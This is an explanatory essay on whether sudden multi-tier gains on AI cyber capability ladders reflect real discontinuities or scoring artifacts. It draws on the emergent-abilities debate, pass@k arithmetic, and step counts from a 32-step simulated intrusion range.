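# Jumps across several tiers of an AI capability ladder: real discontinuities or measurement artifacts?

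## What a capability ladder measures, and three meanings of a jump

A capability ladder is a test suite whose tasks are grouped into tiers from easy to expert. AI developers and government institutes use ladders to look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks. For each new model, evaluators report the share of tasks it solved in each tier. Sometimes a model does far better than its predecessor on two or more tiers at once. Such a multi-tier jump may mean that ability changed abruptly, or that ability rose at its usual pace and something in the test made the rise look sudden. Telling these apart requires being clear about what the scores measure and what "jump" means.

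### Why evaluators sort tasks into tiers

Several large developers have published safety frameworks that name, in advance, capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards. Testing then has to establish whether a new model has any of these capabilities, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on its member developers' practices. A test set only at the dangerous level is poorly suited to this, because models can score zero on it for years, and a zero doesn't show whether a model is nowhere near the threshold or one small improvement short of it.

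Easier tasks below the threshold give an earlier signal. The Frontier Model Forum calls such measurements leading indicators, and reports that some developers have begun to write tasks "with graduated difficulty levels" or to split a hard challenge into its component skills. Developers use the indicators to decide how closely to examine a model. A model that shows only incremental gains can go through a streamlined, mostly automated process within days, but a jump in the indicators may lead to much more thorough testing and tighter security for the rest of the model's training.

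A capability ladder gives advance warning. If models start to solve the apprentice tasks this year, the people who build safeguards have some reason to expect the practitioner tasks next, and some time to prepare. A jump across several tiers takes that time away, whether the jump is real or an artifact. A better ladder would restore the warning if the test produced the jump, but not if the models' ability really did leap.

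The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models since 2023, runs one of the best-documented ladders. Its tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the designers hide a short string, the flag, on a vulnerable computer system, and the model has to find and exploit the weakness to retrieve it. Grading is easy because a program compares the strings and records success or failure. But *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the design of such tests, notes that this binary result makes progress hard to measure.

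Expert reviewers rate each task by the skill a person would need to solve it. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) set out the scale in their joint test of OpenAI's o1. A technical non-expert, such as a software engineer, has technical experience but little or no knowledge of cybersecurity. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience in the field, a practitioner has three to ten, and an expert is a veteran with deep knowledge of several of its branches. A non-expert task might require a model to reverse-engineer an obfuscated program, and an apprentice task might require it to break out of a "chroot jail", a walled-off part of a Linux file system. The suite had 47 tasks in 2024, only two of them at expert level. By spring 2026 it had 95, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

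These ratings are judgments about people, and the boundaries between them are imprecise. The jail task counts as apprentice level for exploiting vulnerabilities but as non-expert level for network operations. US AISI and UK AISI also warned that the tasks are not guaranteed to resemble the real work of the people the tiers are named after. The definitions have changed too. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) defines an apprentice as someone with less than one year of experience.

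Still, for some years models reached the tiers in the order that the ladder implies. The AI Security Institute found that the best models began to average above 20% on non-expert tasks in late 2022 and on apprentice tasks in late 2024, and that a model first completed an expert task in the second quarter of 2025. The two intervals are hard to compare, even though the second is much shorter, because completing a single task is a much lower bar than averaging 20%. About a year later, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on the expert tier for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

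### The numbers a ladder yields

The pass rate is the share of tasks or attempts that count as full successes. A model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators usually run each task several times. Pass@1 is the average success rate over all attempts. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits cases where an attacker could easily check whether an attempt had worked and try again.

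US AISI gave o1 ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks in Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag challenges. US AISI and UK AISI report a pass@1 of 34.5%, which is the average success rate per attempt, and a pass@10 of 45%, which is the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts. If every task had offered the same 34.5% chance on each independent attempt, ten attempts would have solved more than 98% of them. The actual share is much lower because the tasks vary widely in difficulty. o1 solved at least a dozen of them on all ten attempts and never solved 22. A pass rate averages over these differences, so an account of ability has to address them.

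Equal gains in percentage points can also mean very different changes in the failure rate. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 89% to 99% both add ten points, but the second cuts failures from eleven in a hundred to one. The logit, which is the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), corrects for this. It puts 50% at 0, 73% at 1, 88% at 2 and 95% at 3, with 27%, 12% and 5% at −1, −2 and −3. Each step of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. On this scale, the rise from 50% to 60% is 0.4 and the rise from 89% to 99% is 2.5.

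The Rasch model (a statistical model, not an AI one) places ability and difficulty on the logit scale together:

logit(p) = ability − difficulty

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds at it half the time. Statisticians estimate both numbers from the record of which models solved which tasks. Difficulty therefore means difficulty for AI models, which may not match the human skill levels in the tier names. Ability is latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly. Suppose a model with ability 3 replaces one with ability 1.

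| Difficulty of the task | Pass rate at ability 1 | Pass rate at ability 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 95% |
| 1 | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | 12% | 50% |

In every row, ability rises by 2 and the odds of success rise by a factor of about 7.4. The pass rate rises by 22 percentage points on the easiest task and by 38 on each of the others.

A time horizon expresses ability in units that mean something to an outsider. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The research non-profit METR introduced the measure for software tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give it an exact form. Let p(t) be the model's chance of success on tasks that take a person time t, and assume that this chance falls as t grows. The 50% time horizon is then the t at which p(t) equals one half.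 To estimate the curve, Nguyen and Fithian take as their baseline

logit(p) = α − β log₂(t)

where α belongs to the individual AI model and β is common to all of them. This is the Rasch formula with the logarithm of human time, scaled by β, in the place of difficulty. Whenever α rises by β, the horizon doubles. Steady growth in ability thus shows up as a horizon that doubles at regular intervals.

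The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the test suite. Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

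### Three claims in one word

Someone who says that a model "jumped" may be claiming any of three things.

The strongest is that the underlying quantity, ability itself, changed abruptly. This needs some unpacking, because every released model is a separate product and ability always moves in steps from one release to the next. The claim has content only if ability leaps along something that could have carried it smoothly, such as the course of a single training run or the amount of computation that goes into successive models. (The dispute over "emergent abilities" in language models is about a claim of this sort.)

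A weaker claim is that by a given date models could do more than extrapolating the earlier trend would have suggested. A result is a trend break if it lies above the trend by more than the trend's uncertainty.

The weakest of the three claims is that two consecutive measurements differ greatly, and it is the only one anyone can read directly from a ladder.

Consecutive measurements can differ greatly even when ability rises in a straight line. Suppose ability rises by 1 every quarter and a tier consists of tasks of difficulty 0. Evaluators test a model with ability −2 and do not test another until a year later, when ability has reached +2. The pass rate goes from 12% to 88%. On a slightly harder tier, at difficulty 0.5, it goes from 8% to 82%. This is a multi-tier jump, but tests in every quarter would have given 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% on the easier tier, with no abrupt change or departure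 from trend.

Progress can also depart from its trend by speeding up gradually. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that cyber time horizons doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it estimated that they had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The slower rate gives 2.8-fold growth in a year and the faster one 5.9-fold. After a year at the faster rate, a forecast based on the slower one would be too low by a factor of about two, even though the curve has no step. Early on, a faster trend is hard to distinguish from a one-off leap. The Institute left open which of these explained the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the models that most exceeded its earlier trends.

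Conversely, a quantity may stop changing for a while and then return to its earlier trend in one step. The change is abrupt, but anyone extrapolating that trend would have predicted the new level.

### Sizing a departure in years of progress

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, gives "departed from its earlier trend" an exact meaning. It looked for sudden progress in the history of technology and measured each case by how many years early the progress came. For example, if a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been climbing by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

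Because of the subtraction at the end, there is no discontinuity under the rules in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* if a hundred years pass without progress and a hundred years' worth then comes all at once. The method measures only departures from trend, not abruptness itself.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it represents at least ten years of progress, and large if it represents at least a hundred. It reserves the word "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend, because a departure from a trend that the data barely supported is unsurprising. AI Impacts judged 20 of the 88 discontinuities of at least ten years in its collection to be robust, and its researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities. The definition also works for smaller departures. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the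 development of AGI* illustrates it with a 2007 step in computer chess worth a bit over five years of progress.

Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity depends heavily on which earlier trend one assumes. Assuming linear or exponential growth, AI Impacts found eleven discontinuities between 1637 and 1876 in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship, each equal to ten to a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. It also found a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential, that leaves no discontinuities in the same data.

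For AI models, months are a more natural unit than years. Suppose the time horizon doubles three times, from 30 minutes to four hours, between two models released 4.7 months apart. Against a trend that doubles every 4.7 months, the new model represents 14.1 months of progress and comes 9.4 months early. Against a trend that doubles every 8 months, it represents 24 months of progress and comes about 19 months early. The same measurements therefore make the model about twice as early against the slower trend.

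A jump in the pass rate on a hard tier often can't be converted into years of past progress. If every earlier model scored zero, the past rate of progress on that tier is also zero, so a single success would count as infinitely many years of progress.

A multi-tier jump on its own therefore shows only that consecutive scores differ greatly, and four features of the testing could produce one without any break in ability. All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for a long task until the model gets every step right, so small gains on each step can produce a sudden rise in completed tasks. Tiers with different names may be close in difficulty for AI models, so one moderate gain in ability can move a model up several tiers. If a tier has few tasks, or its score is near the floor or the ceiling, chance and the limits of the scale can hide progress for a while and then exaggerate it. Ordinary progress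 can also look like a single step when many months pass between tested models, or when the evaluators change the harness (the software, tools and budget with which a model runs) between tests.

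## The argument that sharp jumps come from the choice of metric

The idea that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a leap comes from a dispute over what abilities language models gain as they get larger. By 2022 researchers knew that a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers increase its size, training data and training computation, a pattern known as a scaling law. But scores on some individual tasks did not seem to follow such a curve.

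### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". As scale increases, the score stays near the level of random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. The paper argues that extrapolating from smaller models would therefore not have predicted the ability.

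One example is a set of problems that involve adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

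Flat scores like these misled people. GPT-3 failed a test of word meaning even at its full 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be at fault and proposed a redesign. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and without that redesign.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also considered whether scoring could explain the jumps. Exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, may hide small gains that compound. On six tasks with apparent emergence, the probability of the right answer was already improving among small models whose scores had not moved. But the paper called scoring "at best an incomplete explanation", because emergence also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option.

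### From smooth error to a steep score

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the remark about scoring into a full alternative explanation. Their starting premise is that a model's error on each token falls smoothly with scale. They measure the error by the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct token. For illustration, they let the loss follow a power law in the number of parameters N:

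loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

so that

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

The next premise concerns the metric. If an answer has L tokens and the score requires all of them to be correct, and if errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of full credit is

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not really independent. They keep the approximation because the curves it produces look like the published ones.

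Suppose an answer is five tokens long, and the loss is 1.6 for a model with 100 million parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all five are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
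| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The first tenfold increase in parameters more than doubles the chance of getting a token right, but raises the exact-match score by less than two percentage points. The step from 10 to 100 billion parameters raises per-token accuracy by only 15 points and the exact-match score by 23. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores would conclude that the small models were not improving with size and that ability jumped at around 10 billion parameters.

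The rise also looks sharper when the test has few problems or few model sizes are tested. On 50 problems, the model with a true accuracy of 1.8% would score zero about 40% of the time, and the smallest model would almost always score zero. If nobody had trained the 10-billion-parameter model, the scores would go from 2% straight to 37%.

Under this particular power law, requiring a longer answer shifts the curve toward larger models without making it steeper. Requiring five tokens instead of one multiplies the exponent by five, which has the same effect as making the model about 200 times smaller (2.3 tenfold steps). More of the models therefore fall on the flat early part of the curve, as they would on a harder task.

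Multiple-choice grading distorts scores in a different way. A question counts as correct if the right option has the highest probability, so with two options a move from 49% to 51% turns a failure into a success. Schaeffer and colleagues use this to answer the point about classification tasks. They propose using metrics that register small gains. Token edit distance counts the additions, deletions and replacements of tokens needed to correct an answer, and it falls roughly in proportion to the error per token. For multiple-choice questions, the Brier score sums the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the actual outcome.

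### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match scores stayed flat and then rose suddenly as the models got larger. Under token edit distance, the same outputs improved smoothly with scale. Only the scoring differed, so a change in the models can't explain why just one graph shows a jump.

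They then generated more test problems. On the larger test, every model scored above chance even under exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers became longer, as p^L implies. This is good evidence that the small models' true accuracy was above zero, even where it had appeared to be zero. It is weaker evidence that accuracy improves smoothly with model size, because the four sizes tested were far apart. The largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next, and an abrupt change somewhere between them would have looked the same.

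For models its researchers could not query, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published results on BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. If emergence were a property of the models and tasks, it should appear under any reasonable metric. For each combination of task, metric and model family, the paper computed a score that compares the total rise across scale with the typical step between neighboring models. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. Exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities annotated by hand by a co-author of the 2022 paper "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models".

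Schaeffer and colleagues argue that BIG-Bench often scores one task by several metrics and that emergence is missing under metrics other than those two, so that percentage doesn't just reflect how many tasks use them. When they re-scored LaMDA's results with the Brier score on tasks where it had shown emergence under multiple-choice grading, the leaps disappeared.

Finally, the researchers deliberately produced emergence in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt transitions. In networks trained to compress and reconstruct small photographs, the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, an "ability" to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly on single images, but seemed to improve abruptly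 when the score required every image in a set to be classified correctly. These results show that the choice of metric can create the pattern, but not that it did so in any particular language model.

The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models, only arguing that the cases reported so far are likely a mirage. Elsewhere they go further and call the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible". They also warn about multiple comparisons, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which gives tens of thousands of combinations, and some would show a leap by chance.

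### Abilities that stay at chance on continuous metrics

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found cases where a continuous metric did not reveal gradual progress beneath a flat score, as it always should if the choice of metric explained every sharp jump. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text. For each model, they compared the pre-training loss (its average prediction error on the training text) with its performance on 12 sets of tasks.

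Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the task sets, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school math problems), models stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but a model that is only guessing can improve its score by spreading probability more evenly across the options. If it gives each of four options a probability of 25%, its score is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, the best possible without reading the question. The models did no better than 0.75 until their loss fell below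 2.2. This is a serious problem for the LaMDA re-scoring, because the Brier score can improve smoothly without any improvement at the task.

In these experiments, improvement still starts suddenly, but past the threshold performance "gradually climbs", so the curve bends rather than jumps. The experiments tested continuous metrics only on the two exams and scored the math problems only by exact match. Du and colleagues also caution that loss values are not comparable between models trained on different texts, and that larger models need not have further thresholds.

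Schaeffer himself, with Schoelkopf and other colleagues, offers a possible reason for the flat stretch in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the score on each question tracked training computation. When the score was the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written, its correlation with computation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of the questions on a typical benchmark. The share fell to about 40% when they counted only the probability of the correct answer relative to the listed options. Switching to the Brier score did not restore it, and grading answers as right or wrong lowered it further.

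Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives 40% to the correct answer out of four. It answers correctly if the remaining 60% is spread evenly over the other three, but incorrectly if it all falls on one of them. As models grow, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect options tend to rise together, but those of the incorrect options can vary by orders of magnitude for the same probability of the correct one. Schaeffer and colleagues add that these fluctuations do not cancel out when averaged over many questions. A model could therefore become steadily better at producing plausible answers to exam questions while remaining unable to pick out the correct one, which would fit the flat stretch that Du and colleagues observed.

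The 2023 paper defined emergence by two properties, sharpness and unpredictability, and proposed better metrics as a way to remove both. Given the 2024 results, better metrics remove at most the sharpness, because a continuous score can rise smoothly and still be hard to predict.

### Same size, different outcomes

The studies so far mostly trained one model at each size. But training involves chance, because a random seed sets the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition with 200 different seeds at each size. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others of the same size had not, and few were in between.

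Zhao and colleagues re-scored the models by their loss on the worst token of each answer, a continuous measure, to rule out an effect of exact-match scoring. The two clusters remained. As the models grew, the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

Training only one model at each size can turn such a gradual rise into a leap. If the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes, a researcher who trains one model at each size will see a single clean switch from failure to success 57% of the time, and chance will determine the size at which it happens. The leap is real in the sense that one model has the skill and the next smaller one lacks it, but there is no threshold at which the skill becomes learnable. The experiments did find one threshold, at a much smaller scale.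 Practically no run succeeded with fewer than three layers or with only one attention head per layer, and the cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly just above those limits.

Training large models hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomized the last layers 80 times, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all scored at about the guessing level or higher. The loss on MMLU questions also formed clusters, but the ordinary training loss did not.

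The models scoring near zero had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the abrupt part of this result reflects whether models learned the format and is weak evidence about their knowledge. The partly randomized models are also only a stand-in for independent training runs.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) looks for the cause of sharp jumps inside the models. It uses Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints, at sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters and with ten seeds per size. In one of its minimal tasks, the model sees a sequence of numbers that starts to repeat and has to predict the next number. The answer is a single token, so L is 1 and the p^L argument can't explain a jump on this task.

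The probability of the correct token nevertheless stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of this jump varied from seed to seed, and some of the smaller models never learned the repetition task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and at 160 and 410 million parameters all ten runs learned it.

The rise coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens feed into a prediction. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the rise and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This restored most of the missing performance, which suggests that the earlier checkpoint lacked these attention patterns.

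A defender of the metric explanation could reply that probability also distorts changes near zero. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would be invisible on a probability scale, even though the loss would have halved. Baherwani and colleagues partly answer this with experiments on artificial tasks, in which they tracked the loss directly. The loss also stayed on long plateaus and then dropped sharply, and each drop they examined corresponded to the model learning one part of the correct attention pattern. When they built a bias toward that pattern into the model, the plateaus vanished and the model learned almost at once.

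These findings are compatible with smooth scaling laws. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each abruptly and at a different time, its average error across them falls smoothly. It is therefore safe to assume that error declines smoothly on text in general, but not on any one narrow skill.

### From model families to capability ladders

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a text from October 2026, still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhilin Zhao (2026) includes the sequence of models, the distribution of tasks and the scoring function in the definition of an ability, so a claim of emergence has to specify all three. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's sequence was a family of similar models of increasing size, and their central test scored one fixed set of outputs in two ways. A capability ladder's sequence is instead whatever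 models developers happened to release, in order of date.

The same scoring arithmetic applies to capability-ladder evaluations. Capture-the-flag tasks are graded pass or fail, so they are exact-match tests. When a task requires several successes in a row, as in the long attack simulations that some evaluators run, p^L applies with L counting steps instead of tokens. Evaluators can also use the same remedies. They can run more attempts per task to distinguish a 2% success rate from zero, and if they keep full records of old attempts, they can re-score them with partial credit.

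An all-or-nothing score may still be the right measure for a safety test, because an attacker gains little from completing four-fifths of an intrusion. Partial credit is useful alongside it as an early sign of progress towards a completed attack.

The premise of smooth improvement is harder to apply to a capability ladder, because it rests on scaling laws for models that differ mainly in size and amount of training. Models on a ladder also differ in their training data and methods, and often in the tools they have during the test. These differences can matter more than size. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, although LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suggest better data and differences in architecture as likely reasons.

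For this reason, p^L can't show whether ability rose gradually or suddenly between two models on a ladder. In the table above, raising the chance of getting each token right from 67% to 90% raises the exact-match score from 14% to 61%, and the scores would be the same in either case. Evidence that the scoring produced the jump has to come from measurements of the individual steps.

The experiments with random seeds also suggest how a real abrupt change could raise scores on several tiers at once. When a Qwen model learned the multiple-choice format, it became able to score on law, history and physics questions, because all of them depended on the format. If tasks in several tiers depend on one skill, such as operating a command line reliably, a model that learns the skill could improve on all of those tiers together. So far the evidence for such all-or-nothing learning comes from models with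 at most 1.5 billion parameters, mostly on artificial or very simple tasks.

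## All-or-nothing scoring of tasks with many steps

All-or-nothing scoring can hide steady progress on a long attack, just as it can on a long answer. Whether it did in a particular case depends on how far the failed attempts got. The AI Security Institute published this for one of its hardest tests, where the gap between the two best models looks much larger when measured by completed attacks than by completed steps.

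### The Last Ones

Even an expert-level capture-the-flag task tests a few skills in isolation, whereas a real intrusion links dozens of steps on many machines. To test the whole chain, the AI Security Institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which a model has to get from reconnaissance to full takeover. The attack has 32 steps, which the Institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and actions that would set off alarms carry no penalty.

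In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), models could use up to 100 million tokens per run. They received feedback only on whether they had completed the task, but the evaluators also recorded how many steps each run completed.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did not complete the whole attack in any of its ten runs. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three runs out of ten. The average number of completed steps rose from 16 to 22. For the same runs, the score therefore rose from 0% to 30% under all-or-nothing scoring and from 50% to 69% under partial credit.

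The essay *How good is Mythos?* adds that Opus 4.6 completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best run and argues that the first full completion therefore doesn't imply a large jump in capability.

### Thirty-two equal steps

Suppose that a model succeeds at every step with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a run ends at the first failure. Then

chance of completing the attack = p^32

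mean steps completed = p + p² + … + p^32 = p(1 − p^32)/(1 − p)

The first formula is the exact-match formula with steps in place of answer tokens. The second adds up the chances of completing at least one step, at least two, and so on.

| Success rate per step | Runs completed | Mean steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 6 |
| 0.91 | 5% | 10 |
| 0.963 | 30% | 18 |
| 0.984 | 60% | 25 |

Between the second row and the third, the failure rate per step falls from 9% to just under 4%. The mean number of steps less than doubles, but completed runs become six times as common.

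To raise completions from 5% to 60%, a model has to gain 1.8 on the logit of its success at each step. On a single-step task, the same rise would take a gain of about 3.4. The chain therefore makes the rise more abrupt by roughly halving the improvement needed. It also delays the rise until models succeed at more than nine steps in ten, so a model that is good at each step still scores poorly.

On these assumptions, a model that averages 16 steps has a success rate of about 0.953 per step and completes about 22% of its runs. It has about a 9% chance of completing none of ten runs and a 91% chance of completing at least one. Opus 4.6 would have been somewhat unlucky to complete none, and being the first model to complete the attack would be weak evidence about Mythos Preview's ability. A model that averages 22 steps has a success rate of about 0.976 per step, completes about 46% of its runs,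 and has a 25% chance of completing three or fewer of ten.

In this picture the failure rate per step halved, from 4.7% to 2.4%, and the true completion rate roughly doubled. That is a considerable improvement, but nothing like the change from "cannot" to "can" that the counts of zero and three suggest. (How much ten runs can establish is a separate problem.)

Both models completed fewer runs than their step counts imply, though. This could be chance, or the steps may not be equally hard.

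### When one step blocks the rest

The equal-steps calculation simplifies the test. Steps in a real attack call for different skills. A model can also retry after a failure, so "success" at a step means getting past it before the model runs out of tokens.

Suppose instead that 31 of the steps are easy, each with a 99% success rate, and that step 18 is hard. An older model gets past it 2% of the time and a newer one 50% of the time. The older model then averages about 16 steps and completes 1.5% of its runs, and the newer one averages about 21 steps and completes 37%. These figures fit the published results about as well as the equal-steps figures do. But here the models differ only on step 18, where the newer one is far better.

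The averages of 16 and 22 steps are therefore consistent with either a moderate improvement across all steps or a large improvement in one skill. Checking where failed runs ended could distinguish these explanations. They would cluster just before a single difficult step, but would be spread along the chain if all steps were equally hard.

The published figures give mixed evidence. Opus 4.6's best run got to 28 steps, which counts somewhat against a severe obstacle in the middle of the attack. In the example with a hard step 18, the older model would have only about a 16% chance of getting at least one of ten runs past that step.

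Mythos Preview's failed runs are the other clue. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so the other seven averaged about 18. If all steps were equally hard, the failed runs of a model this good should average only about 13 steps. In the example with the hard step, they should average about 15. The actual failed runs got further than either calculation predicts, which would make sense if the main obstacles come late. Seven runs are too few to be confident of this.

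A blocking step can also make the average number of steps completed stall and then jump. If a model always fails step 18, it can complete at most 17 steps. Raising its success rate on all other steps from 95% to 99% would lift the average only from 11 to about 15.5. If its successor also reaches 99% on step 18, the average rises to 27 and the share of runs that finish the task rises from zero to 72%. Partial credit would also show a jump, correctly, because the successor acquired a skill the earlier model lacked.

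Some evidence suggests that models do get stuck in this way. McFadyen and colleagues compared five models on The Last Ones and found that the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving with more tokens well before the limit. They suspect it had hit a capability floor. Three of the other four models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

The AI Security Institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", was meant to test attacks on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview got stuck in a section made up of ordinary office technology and failed to complete the range. A model that is blocked at one step can't show its ability on later ones, so this failure is weak evidence about Mythos Preview's skill with industrial systems. The Institute reported that a later checkpoint did complete the range.

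### Counting the best of several attempts

Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, can also make gradual progress look sudden. If a model's chance of solving a task rises nine percentage points, from 1% to 10% per attempt, its pass@12 rises about sixty points, from 1 − 0.99^12 = 11% to 1 − 0.9^12 = 72%.

Pass@k scores are common in cyber evaluations. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research institute's review of public evidence, OpenAI runs each of its capture-the-flag exercises 16 times and reports pass@12. On its 15 internal cyber ranges, it reports pass@16 and gives no credit for partial completion.

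A chain of steps succeeds only if every step does, whereas pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Requiring every step to succeed shifts the rise in the score towards stronger models, while allowing repeated attempts shifts it towards weaker ones. Both make the rise steeper. When the logit of success on a single attempt increases by 1, the ordinary pass rate rises by at most about 25 percentage points, while pass@12 can rise by about 35. The completion rate for a 32-step chain can rise by about 36 points when the logit of success at each step increases by 1.

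Pass@k can be misleading about typical performance on a long chain. If success per step rises from 0.85 to 0.91 on the 32 equal steps, completions go from 0.6% to 5%, but pass@16 goes from 8% to 55%. Under pass@16, the better model would get credit for completing the attack more often than not, even though its average run still ends before completing the tenth step.

These figures assume that each attempt at a task has the same independent chance of success. The effect is weaker when tasks vary widely in difficulty, as they did for o1 on Cybench. If a model has a 10% pass rate because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, its pass@12 is also 10%.

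### A ladder with sixteen rungs

Epoch AI lists scores of 0% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark on CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks that counts only complete runs. Partial credit could show which model came closer, but it must be designed carefully.

In an early version of this approach, Cybench split the main objective of a challenge into subtasks, each with its own question, as Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. One question is which file contains a flaw that lets an attacker bypass a one-time password. The model can infer from this that such a flaw exists, so the subtasks measure how well it does with guidance rather than how far it gets alone.

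*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) awards partial credit without guiding the model through the attack. It asks models to turn each of 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into a working attack. The models receive the code change that fixed the bug, so the test measures exploitation rather than discovery. A program checks for 16 achievements, called flags, in five tiers. V8 has a sandbox, a walled-off area of memory meant to contain the damage from a bug, and the tiers distinguish control of memory inside it from control outside it.

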